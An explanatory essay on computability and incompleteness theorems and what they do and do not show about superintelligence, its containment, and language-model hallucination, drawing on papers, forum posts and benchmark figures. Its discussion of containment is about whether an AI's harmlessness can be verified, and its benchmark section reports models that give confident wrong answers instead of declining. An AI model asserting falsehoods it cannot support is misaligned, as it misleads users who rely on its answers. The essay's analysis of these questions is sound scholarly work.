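# What the halting problem and Gödel's theorems imply about superintelligence and its control

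## What the halting problem, Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorems establish

In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that some mathematical tasks lie beyond any fixed set of axioms and beyond any computer program. Some people conclude from these theorems that superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, cannot exist, because every machine has limits that human thought escapes. Others conclude that it could exist but that nobody could contain it or make sure beforehand that it is harmless. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defends the second view and traces the impossibility to "fundamental limits inherent to computing itself".

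### Programs, universal machines and the Church–Turing thesis

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) gave this idea a mathematical form. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with one symbol. At every step the machine scans one square. Its condition and the square's contents determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Turing's first example needs only four conditions to print 010101... forever.

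Turing also showed how to turn any machine's table of instructions into a single whole number. For the machine that prints 010101..., one such number has 47 digits. Since a number can go on a tape, a program can take another program, or even itself, as input. A single machine, called a universal machine, can read the description of any other machine from its tape and compute whatever that machine would compute. It can therefore run any program, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory.

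The step from "no Turing machine can do this" to "no algorithm can do this" relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that can be computed by what logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite set of exact instructions that produces its result in finitely many steps and that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, without any insight or ingenuity. Part of the evidence for the thesis is that Alonzo Church, working independently of Turing, started from a very different definition of calculability and arrived at the same class of functions. The thesis has no accepted proof, because "effective method" is an informal notion. Turing described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

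The Church–Turing thesis is about what people can compute by following rules, and it leaves open what people are and what else they can do. The philosopher John Searle wrote that the possibility of simulating a brain on a digital computer follows trivially from the thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this inference because Church and Turing's arguments don't support any claim about simulating physical systems, and the truth of such a claim depends on the laws of physics. For example, a machine that performed each step in half the time of the step before would finish infinitely many steps in twice the time of its first step, and it could compute things that no Turing machine can. Nobody knows how to build one, but its existence would not contradict the thesis. So someone can accept the thesis and deny that minds are computers. The distinction makes little difference for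 AI that runs on ordinary digital hardware, because a Turing machine can run the same program whatever turns out to be true of brains.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. A yes-no question like this one, with infinitely many cases, is decidable if one algorithm stops with the right answer in every case, and undecidable if no algorithm does.

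Textbooks usually credit Turing's 1936 paper with the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not appear in the paper, and that Turing meant his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that it is undecidable whether a machine goes on printing digits forever, and whether it ever prints a particular symbol. The second question is essentially the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu find the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis, and the now familiar argument in a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene. The argument goes like this.

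1. Suppose there is a halting-checker H. Given any program p and any input x, H always stops, and it correctly outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p does not.
2. Write a new program Q, which takes a program p as its input. Q first runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is p itself.
3. If H outputs "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "no", Q stops at once.
4. Q is itself a program, so it can serve as its own input. Run Q on Q.
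5. If Q halts on Q, then H must have output "yes", and in that case Q went into the endless loop. If Q does not halt on Q, then H must have output "no", and in that case Q stopped. Both possibilities are contradictory.
6. Everything except H was ordinary programming. So there is no such H.

The argument holds however H is designed, so the theorem applies to a superintelligence that is a program just as it does to a simple checking tool.

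Suppose somebody offers a real program as a halting-checker. The recipe produces a specific program Q for which the checker either gives a wrong output or never produces one. If the checker never outputs anything false, it must produce no output for Q. But then Q never halts when run on itself, because it is stuck in step 2 waiting for that output, and anyone who knows that the checker is never wrong can work this out. A programmer could add the missing answer to the checker by hand, but the repaired checker is a different program, and the recipe produces a different Q for it.

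### Reductions and Rice's theorem

Mathematicians usually handle a new problem by reduction instead of repeating this argument. A reduction translates one problem into another, so that solving the second would solve the first. Hamkins and Nenu give a simple reduction from halting to printing. Given any program and input, one can build a second program that behaves exactly like the first, except that it prints a special symbol when the first would halt. The second program prints the symbol if and only if the first halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program will print the symbol would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. To show that a new problem is hard, one has to translate a known hard problem into it; the reverse translation would not prove it hard. Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction, with an act that harms humans in place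 of the printed symbol.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that covers many problems at once. In today's terms, if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. What a program computes means the output it gives for each input, including which inputs produce no output. Two programs that compute the same thing either both have the property or both lack it, however different their code is.

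The proof is another reduction. Suppose an algorithm D decides such a property, and suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks it. (If the looping program has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead, which D decides just as well.) Some other program, Y, has the property. To test whether any given program p halts on an input x, we build a new program N. On any input, N first runs p on x without showing any output. If that run finishes, N then runs Y on the input N received.

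If p halts on x, N computes what Y computes, so N has the property. If p does not halt on x, N never outputs anything, so it computes the same thing as the looping program and lacks the property. Running D on N would therefore show whether p halts on x. Since we can build N without knowing whether p halts on x, D would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so D cannot exist.

Rice's theorem needs both of its conditions, that a property be non-trivial and that it concern what a program computes. A property that every program has, or that none has, is trivially decidable. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which can be decided by counting. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. This is too broad, because having more than 500 internal states is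 such a property and can also be decided by counting.

Some questions about how a machine runs are decidable too. One is whether a machine ever uses more than 500 squares of tape on a given input, which Harvey Mudd College course slides on Rice's theorem list as a structural question. Within 500 squares, there are only finitely many combinations of symbols, position and internal state. Running the machine until it exceeds the limit, stops or repeats an earlier combination therefore answers the question, and one of these must happen. Some other questions outside Rice's theorem are undecidable. For example, whether a program ever executes a particular instruction is not a property of what it computes, since the instruction may not affect the output. The question is still undecidable because the reduction from halting to printing applies to it directly.

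Undecidability remains even when every program is guaranteed to stop. Rice considered programs that give an output for every input, and no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the whole set of outputs that such a program produces. Rice also noted in passing that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", which matters a good deal for any argument about one particular AI system.

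### Confirmable and decidable

The halting problem is undecidable, but if a program halts, one can find this out by running it and waiting. The halting programs are therefore confirmable, meaning that some algorithm eventually outputs "yes" for every program that halts and never for one that doesn't. For programs that don't halt, the algorithm may run forever. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to waiting for a kettle, which can confirm that it boils but not that it never will.

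A certificate is finite evidence that a program has a property, checkable by a procedure that always stops. For a program that halts, the number of steps it takes is a certificate of halting. Running the program for that many steps and seeing whether it has stopped checks the certificate. Finding the certificate may take arbitrarily long, and if the program never halts, the search never ends.

No algorithm can confirm non-halting in every case where it holds. If one could, we could run it alongside the algorithm that confirms halting, alternating steps, on any program and input. The program either halts or runs for ever, so exactly one of the two algorithms would eventually output yes. That would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. It follows that no system of checkable certificates covers all the programs that run for ever.

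An algorithm can still determine whether a great many programs halt. If a machine ever returns to exactly the same tape, position and internal state, it will repeat the same loop forever, and Hamkins and Nenu observe that an algorithm can recognise every case of this kind. No general method can recognise all the programs that run forever without repeating a configuration, though some are easy to judge individually. A program that keeps adding 1 to a number, for example, clearly never stops. Other programs are much harder to judge. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and acts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will eventually act if Goldbach's conjecture is false and never act if it is true, and the conjecture is still open.

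This asymmetry is a problem for safety because "this program never does X" has the same logical form as "this program never halts". Pérez-Acle shows that one can confirm every violation of such a prohibition, but not every case of compliance. A requirement that a program eventually give a valid answer to every request is worse, because one can confirm neither every violation nor every case of compliance. An answer to one request does not show that the next will be answered, and a missing answer may only be late.

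### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's 1931 results are about what formal systems can prove. A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them. The first incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, applies to any formal system F that meets three conditions. F must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. An algorithm must be able to list F's axioms. (The usual requirement is that an algorithm can recognise an axiom, but any system with listable axioms has the same theorems as some system with recognisable axioms.) F must also contain enough arithmetic, either directly or, like set theory, in translation. Robinson arithmetic, a weak system with seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, is enough. If F meets all three conditions, there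 is a statement in its language that F neither proves nor refutes.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to systems that are consistent, have axioms an algorithm can list, and contain enough arithmetic. Its conclusion depends on all three conditions. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it leaves nothing unproved. Taking all the true statements of arithmetic as axioms gives a complete system, but no algorithm can list those axioms. Some systems without enough arithmetic are both complete and decidable, including the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers with both operations, and elementary Euclidean geometry. These examples show that systems outside the theorem's scope are not all trivial.

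By the second incompleteness theorem, such a system F cannot prove its own consistency. The standard proofs require F to contain somewhat more arithmetic than the first theorem does, roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, which adds a limited form of mathematical induction. Popular accounts leave out a further condition, that "F is consistent" must be translated into arithmetic using a formula for provability that behaves as provability should. With a sufficiently contrived formula, F can prove a statement that is true exactly when F is consistent.

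Gödel's first theorem follows from the halting problem in a few lines. Scott Aaronson's *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* (2011) describes this proof, which many computer scientists prefer to Gödel's own. Suppose that F can express statements about Turing machines, has listable axioms, and is both complete and sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Given any machine M, we could search through all possible proofs in F until we found one showing that M halts or that M runs for ever. We would eventually find one because F is complete, and its conclusion would be true because F is sound. This procedure would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such F exists.

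This argument assumes that F is sound, which is a stronger assumption than consistency because a consistent system can still prove false statements. Suppose that M never halts but F proves that it does. No finite run of M can contradict this false statement, for the same reason that no finite run can confirm that a program never halts, so F might still be consistent. Gödel's own proof needed an assumption stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness, and in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough.

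Aaronson also derives Rosser's stronger version from programs, using a different problem, and credits essentially the same argument to a 1967 textbook by Kleene. A program is given a machine that may accept, reject or run forever. If the machine accepts or rejects, the program must give the same answer. If the machine runs forever, the program may give either answer, but it must stop. No program can do this, because one could turn it into a program that does the opposite of whatever a given machine does when run on its own code, and running that new program on its own code would produce a contradiction. But a complete and consistent F would make such a program possible, since the program could search for a proof or disproof in F of "M accepts". Consistency is enough here because, if M accepts or rejects, F can prove which by following the finite run, and a wrong answer would contradict that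 proof.

The proof of the second theorem uses a statement G, constructed by Gödel, for which F proves that G holds if and only if F does not prove G. If F did prove G, then F would also prove that it proves G (a proof is a finite object, and F has enough arithmetic to check it), and from this and the equivalence F would prove the negation of G. So if F is consistent, F does not prove G, and G is therefore true. This reasoning can be carried out within F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) derives the second theorem from facts about programs, along with Löb's theorem, a related result about when a system can prove that its own proofs are reliable.

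"Unprovable" in these theorems means unprovable in F. Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a larger system that proves G in one line, but that system has an unprovable statement of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives less artificial examples, such as Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero. It is not provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Reuben Goodstein proved it with stronger methods in 1944, 38 years before Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic was too weak to prove it. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, also using methods that go beyond it.

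Logicians also call a single statement such as G "undecidable" in a chosen system such as F when the system neither proves nor refutes it. The halting problem is undecidable in the different sense that no algorithm correctly answers all of its infinitely many questions.

### "No one method" and "for all cases"

The halting theorem shows that every algorithm for deciding whether programs halt fails on some case. Which case depends on the algorithm, and there is no yes-no question that every algorithm gets wrong. A given program with a given input either halts or does not, so either an algorithm that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" is right about it. A single program with a fixed input therefore cannot be undecidable, even if nobody knows which answer is right, as with a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Neither can any finite collection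 of such cases, since an algorithm could look up the correct answers in a table.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, notes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The undecidability theorems are worst-case results. Each shows that every method fails on at least one case, but not how common such cases are.

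Gödel's theorem comes closest to a statement about one system. If a formal system F is sound, has listable axioms and includes enough arithmetic, it can prove that any halting program halts by going through the finite run. F cannot settle every halting question, so there must be a particular program that never halts although F cannot prove it. Here too the order matters, because F is chosen first and the program depends on it. A stronger system can prove that this program never halts, but people can rely on that proof only if they have good reason to trust the stronger axioms.

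An argument from these theorems to a conclusion about one particular AI system therefore needs a further premise that connects judging that system with judging all programs. Alfonseca and colleagues supply one by assuming that a superintelligence's program must be able to simulate a universal machine, with inputs that include everything such a machine could run.

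## Common errors in applying these theorems to AI

Many arguments about AI omit this connecting premise or one of a theorem's conditions. Six mistakes recur in forum posts, popular essays and sometimes research papers.

### From every program to one program

The simplest mistake is to conclude from "no method works for every program" that "nobody can establish anything about this program". The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* makes this mistake. It discusses thought experiments in which one AI agent reads another's source code and works out how it will decide. The poster correctly objected that, by Rice's theorem, no agent can do this reliably for arbitrary code, but then concluded that an agent couldn't determine how one particular agent makes decisions, even an exact copy of itself.

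The conclusion omits the word "arbitrary". One reply gave the example of a program that consists only of the instruction "return 0", which clearly halts even though the halting problem is undecidable. Another mentioned programming languages such as Coq, which accept a program only if an automatic check has established that it halts. These languages also reject some programs that would halt. A third reply was that the same reasoning would stop us from showing anything about any program. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it adds two numbers correctly, yet engineers make calculators that add correctly.

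The core of the post is defensible. A designer who wants to hide how an agent decides can choose code that defeats a known analyser. So it matters who picks the program, and anyone arguing from Rice's theorem needs a reason to think the program in question is one that defeats analysis.

### From one formal system to all knowledge

Gödel proved that each suitable formal system leaves some statement unproved. It doesn't follow that some statement is unprovable in all of them, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. Harper (2026) misses this distinction in *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit*, a popular essay on Gödel and AI, when he credits Gödel with proving that "mathematics itself contained truths it could never reach".

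Every true statement is provable in some formal system, since one can add it as an axiom, but a proof from an axiom that nobody has reason to believe can't convince anyone. Showing that a truth is unknowable therefore requires an argument about which axioms people or AI systems could ever have good reason to accept, and Gödel's theorem doesn't provide one.

We can often know something without proving it. We know that aspirin relieves headaches, though nobody has derived this from axioms. If Peano arithmetic could not prove that some AI controller never opens a certain valve, engineers might prove it from stronger axioms, gather evidence by testing the controller, or weld the valve shut.

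### Gödel's theorem without its conditions

The logician Torkel Franzén wrote *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to its Use and Abuse* (2005) for a general audience. According to Zach's review, the book discusses which informal consequences follow from the incompleteness theorems and, in particular, which do not. In the chapter "Incompleteness Everywhere", Franzén finds it unsurprising that people see applications outside mathematics, because "system", "consistent" and "complete" have technical meanings in logic and several other meanings in ordinary language.

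A constitution, for example, is a system in the ordinary sense, and lawyers may call it incomplete when it has no rule for some dispute. But it has no mechanical rules of inference and contains no arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it and can't explain any gaps it has. The same is true of a society, or of a person whose opinions are consistent.

To apply Gödel's theorem to an AI, one first has to specify a set of statements, such as all the arithmetical statements it would ever assert, and then show that they are consistent with one another and include enough arithmetic. Harper skips this step by calling the theorem a result about "rule-based systems" and adding that all software, including AI, consists of such systems. A payroll program follows rules but proves no theorems. A language model also runs by exact rules, yet it can assert a statement to one user and deny it to another.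 The theorem's conditions are hard to meet for human beings as well as machines, which is one of the difficulties for John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that the theorem places human minds above machines. The halting theorem has no such conditions and applies to all software.

### Undecidable, random and unpredictable

Some people mistake "undecidable" for "random" or "unpredictable", and wrongly infer that an advanced AI must be erratic. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable doesn't involve chance, and the program Q that defeats a proposed halting-checker is as deterministic as the checker itself. Conversely, if a program reads ten random bits from a noise source and then stops, we can predict that it will stop even though we can't predict the bits.

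The answers to halting questions are also unlike coin flips. Someone who knows only how many programs in a list of a million halt can find out which ones do by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped. The rest will run forever. The count fits into 20 binary digits, so 20 digits are enough to determine a million answers, while a million coin flips almost never have so short a description. The halting problem remains undecidable because no algorithm can find this count for every such list.

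Harper gets this point right, and notes that programs that predict other programs' behaviour most of the time are in routine use. Running any program for a million steps also shows what it does in those steps. The theorem rules out a general method for predicting what programs will do over an unlimited future. People find it hard to predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than they do because of the difference in skill, and they would find it just as hard if the halting problem were decidable.

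### Omniscience, and the exemption of people

The argument that no program can be superintelligent because no program can solve the halting problem fails because a superintelligence would not have to solve it. It would only have to far exceed the best human minds, and no human has a general method for the halting problem either. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without playing perfectly. The theorems do rule out a program that correctly answers every mathematical question, but a program could be superintelligent without doing that.

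A related mistake is to apply a limit to machines while tacitly exempting people. For instance, someone might argue that a human reviewer must check programs because no program can detect every dangerous one. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the reviewer to do better. By the Church–Turing thesis, a reviewer who follows a written procedure is subject to the same limit. If the reviewer relies on insight instead, someone would have to show that human insight covers every case, and mathematicians' failure to settle Goldbach's conjecture since 1742 gives some reason to doubt that it does.

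### The proofs that language models must hallucinate

A well-known argument about language models contains several of these mistakes. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to show that no language model can avoid hallucinating, or producing plausible but false statements. Other researchers have repeated their result in strong terms. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, calls hallucination "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability".

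Xu and colleagues define hallucination in an abstract setting. A ground truth is a function f that assigns exactly one correct output to every finite string of symbols. A language model is a program that produces an output for every such string and changes state as it trains on more examples of f. The model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many examples it has seen, its output differs from f's on at least one string. The proof uses the same kind of diagonal argument as Turing's.

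1. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Take any collection of models that an algorithm can list. Put every training state of every model into one sequence h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, in such a way that hₖ has seen at most the first k examples.
3. Define f(s₀) as some string other than h₀'s output for s₀. Define f(s₁) as some string other than h₁'s output for s₁, and continue in this way.
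4. Each state hₖ is then wrong about sₖ, so every model in the collection hallucinates with respect to f. An algorithm can compute f(sₖ) by running hₖ on sₖ and choosing a different string.

A small change to the argument shows that every state makes infinitely many errors. If, for every k, f(sₖ) differs from the outputs of all the states from h₀ to hₖ on sₖ, then each hₖ is wrong about sₖ and every later input. The argument also works for a collection with only one member, so for every model there is a ground truth that it gets wrong.

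The proof is correct, but it defines the truth, f, by disagreement with the models. Suppose that s₇ is "What is the capital of France?" and that h₇ outputs "Paris". In the world of this proof, "Paris" is then the wrong answer. But f is computable, so some program computes it without error. The theorem therefore shows that no single model can learn every computable function, as E. Mark Gold had shown in a similar setting in 1967. Xu and colleagues extend this result to real models on the grounds that the formal world is part of the real world. But they show only that each model would get some possible set of facts wrong, and they give no reason to think that the actual facts of geography or medicine are such a set.

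Banerjee and colleagues (2024) avoid this difficulty by using the halting problem, where every question has a correct answer. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" to every question of the form "Does this program halt on this input?" is a halting-checker, so it gets at least one question wrong.

This argument assumes that the model must answer every question. A system that can decline to answer need not make any errors. For example, a simple system could run a given program for up to a million steps, output "it halts" if the program stops in that time, and otherwise output "I don't know". It would never assert anything false. Better versions could settle many more cases, but the halting theorem implies that any version that is never wrong must leave some questions unanswered.

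In Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless f gives that same string as the correct output. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but one that answers any question outside its training examples will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is true, but the simple system above would hallucinate only in a world where a program that has just stopped does not halt.

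*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) adds that a question without a provable answer can still have a correct reply. For example, if a model is asked whether the continuum hypothesis (a statement about the sizes of infinite sets) is true, it can reply that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it.

Their main objection is that infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users enter s₀ with probability 1/2, s₁ with probability 1/4, s₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. The errors that the proof guarantees for h₂₀ begin at s₂₀, and their total probability is 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the ground truth, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data and some prior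 knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. But their theorem assumes nothing about the structure of language, so training examples may not help with inputs the model hasn't seen, and "enough" could be far more data than anyone could collect. The theorem is therefore a good reply to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, but it is a poor guide to what real models will do.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as databases, guardrails and human control. The advice may well be sensible, but the diagonal argument does not support human control, because it applies to people too. For any given person, we can define a set of correct answers that differs from what that person would say to each question.

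### How often leading models guess

If these proofs explained the hallucinations that people encounter, one would expect similar models to hallucinate about equally often, since the theorems apply to all of them alike. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has measured how much they differ. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes its test, which has 3,000 questions that models answer in their own words and without tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

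incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all answers that are false, which is usually much lower. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. Out of 100 questions, it would get 58 right, get about 5 wrong (11% of the other 42), and decline or only partly answer the remaining 37.

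In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for its GPT-6.2 Astra. The diagonal argument applies equally to all of these models, since they are all programs, so it can't explain why one guesses almost fifteen times as often as another. It also can't explain any individual error on this test, since a lookup table could hold the right answers to all 3,000 questions.

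Differences in knowledge don't account for the spread. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly, more than Gemini 4 Carbon, but got about 17% wrong, compared with Carbon's 5%. A low rate doesn't prove knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

Models differ in how readily they decline to answer. *Why language models hallucinate* compares two older OpenAI models on another set of factual questions. One declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The other declined only 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. By Artificial Analysis' formula, their hallucination rates would be about 33% and 99%, although they answered almost the same share of questions correctly.

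Artificial Analysis (2025) partly blames tests that reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, which encourages AI companies to train models to attempt every question. Companies can change this behaviour, and the rate can change a lot from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51%, while accuracy had risen only modestly.

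## The argument from Gödel that machines cannot match human minds

It is a mistake to apply these theorems to machines while tacitly exempting people, but some philosophers and mathematicians have openly defended the exemption. They argue that a person can see the truth of a statement that, by Gödel's theorem, a given machine cannot prove, so no machine can match a human mind.

### Turing's reply to the "mathematical objection"

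Turing answered an early form of this argument in his 1947 *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*. He imagined an opponent who points out that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort the provable formulas from the unprovable ones. The opponent argues that a machine built for this job must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would search for new methods of proof and should eventually reach a decision about any formula. Turing replied that this comparison is unfair because we would overlook the mathematician's blunders in trying out new methods, so we should allow the machine some wrong answers too. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

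Turing (1950) returned to the subject in the article that introduced his imitation game, a test in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He pointed out that the interrogator can specify some machine and ask whether it will ever answer "Yes" to any question. The machine being questioned will answer wrongly or never answer if it is related in a certain way to the specified machine.

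Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He admitted that we feel superior when we find a question a machine can't answer correctly, but he gave that feeling little weight. People often give wrong answers too, and we have outdone only that one machine, while another may answer the same question correctly.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel was more cautious than many people who have used his theorem. The logician Wilfried Sieg notes that Gödel was already claiming in 1939 that machines can never replace mathematicians. But in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, Gödel claimed to have established only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. An absolutely unsolvable problem is one that no proof a human mind can conceive would settle.

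The "human mind" in this claim is an idealisation that makes no mistakes and never runs out of time or memory. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, points out that this is far from any real person, since the idealised mind in his formal version knows logical truths with more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. He reconstructs Gödel's argument roughly as follows.

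1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements that the idealised mind can prove.
2. The mind proves only truths, so the machine produces only truths, and Gödel's theorem applies to it.
3. There is therefore a true statement of arithmetic that the machine never produces. It never produces the statement's negation either, because the negation is false.
4. By step 1, the mind can neither prove nor refute this statement, so the problem is absolutely unsolvable.

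So if no problem is absolutely unsolvable, no such machine exists. Both halves of the disjunction could also be true. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and can solve every mathematical problem, but he didn't think he could prove either belief. He hoped a proof would become possible once somebody resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

Gödel concluded that nobody can consistently lay down a set of axioms, be mathematically certain that all of them are correct, and also believe that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who is certain that the axioms are correct is also certain that they are consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem their consistency doesn't follow from the axioms. A finite rule might still produce everything that people can prove, but then we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything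 it produces is correct. Gödel added that people would then mistake their inability to understand themselves for a sign that the mind is inexhaustible.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds are machines, without any alternative. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues in this way:

1. A machine has a definite stock of initial assumptions and of types of operation. What it can produce as true therefore corresponds to the theorems of a formal system.
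2. A machine that models a human mind must be able to do simple arithmetic and must be consistent.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, there is a formula that this machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
6. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model.

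Lucas compares his argument to a game. The mechanist moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas responds with its Gödel formula. The mechanist may add that formula to the machine, or even a routine that keeps adding such formulas, but the result is a different machine with a different Gödel formula. Lucas thinks this answers Turing's remark that nobody can triumph over all machines at once, because he claims only that a mind is different from each machine, not that it is better than all of them together.

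This is a fair answer to that remark, but it doesn't affect Turing's short reply, which concerns step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the formula is true if the machine's system is consistent, and the system can prove this conditional too. To get further than the machine, the person has to know that the system is consistent.

Koellner shows how hard this can be by adding the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis is true, the enlarged system is consistent. If it is false, Peano arithmetic can refute it with a finite calculation, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true. Goldbach's conjecture would serve equally well.

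Lucas could reply that an idealised mind could settle such questions even if we can't. But a mind that could tell whether any given formal system is consistent could do something no Turing machine can do. Koellner objects that this reply therefore assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

### Whether we can know that we are consistent

Lucas (2003) recalls in *The Gödelian Argument* that the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the problem of consistency when Lucas first put the argument to him. Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas's argument needs a formula that the machine cannot prove, but an inconsistent system proves every formula, so the argument would not apply.

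Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but by mistake, and that they withdraw one of the two statements when they notice, whereas an inconsistent system would assert anything. He also considered a machine with a rule that hides its inconsistency, such as rejecting the longer of any two proofs that contradict each other. He thought such a machine too irrational to model a mind, since it would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another merely because of the conclusion. Treating like arguments alike is a reasonable standard for good thinking, but people often fall short of it, and a model of a real person would have to fall short in the same ways.

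Lucas makes the stronger claim that a mind can properly assert its own consistency, on informal grounds that no formal system captures. As an example of proving a system consistent from outside it, he cites Gerhard Gentzen's proof for Peano arithmetic. But that proof concerns a short list of familiar axioms, and Lucas's argument works only if we can also establish the consistency of a system containing everything we are able to prove, including Gentzen's own methods. Our confidence that a system is consistent is also unreliable, since naive set theory, which Lucas himself mentions, was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to be inconsistent.

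Putnam later accused Lucas of confusing two statements. The first is the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods don't lead to contradictions. The second is the enormously complex mathematical statement that would result from formalising all those methods and applying Gödel's theorem to them. Someone could be sure of the first and have no idea whether the second is true. Lucas denied the confusion and said he had argued for a connection between the two.

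In his later defence, Lucas tries to learn from the mechanist whether the proposed machine is consistent. He asks whether it can prove its own Gödel formula. If it can, it is inconsistent, and we can dismiss it as a model of the mind. If it can't, it must be consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, so we know the formula is true.

The logic is sound, but the mechanist may not know the answer. If the mechanist does know, Lucas has learned something that the machine hasn't. A machine given the same answer could also conclude that the formula is true. Lucas would say that it had become a different machine, but he has gained a new premise too. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use similar reasoning to prove a narrower result about systems that never make false claims and that people assume never do.

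The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the possibility that each of us is a machine but can't find out which one. I might then be unable to write down my own Gödel formula, let alone see that it is true. Lucas answers that the mechanist has to specify the machine, and that it must in principle be possible to know which machine is supposed to represent him. If the machine's description were too long for him to understand, other mathematicians and computers could help. But people might be machines even if nobody ever specifies which ones. The mechanist's failure to name the machine would only leave mechanism unproved, whereas Lucas set out to show that it is false.

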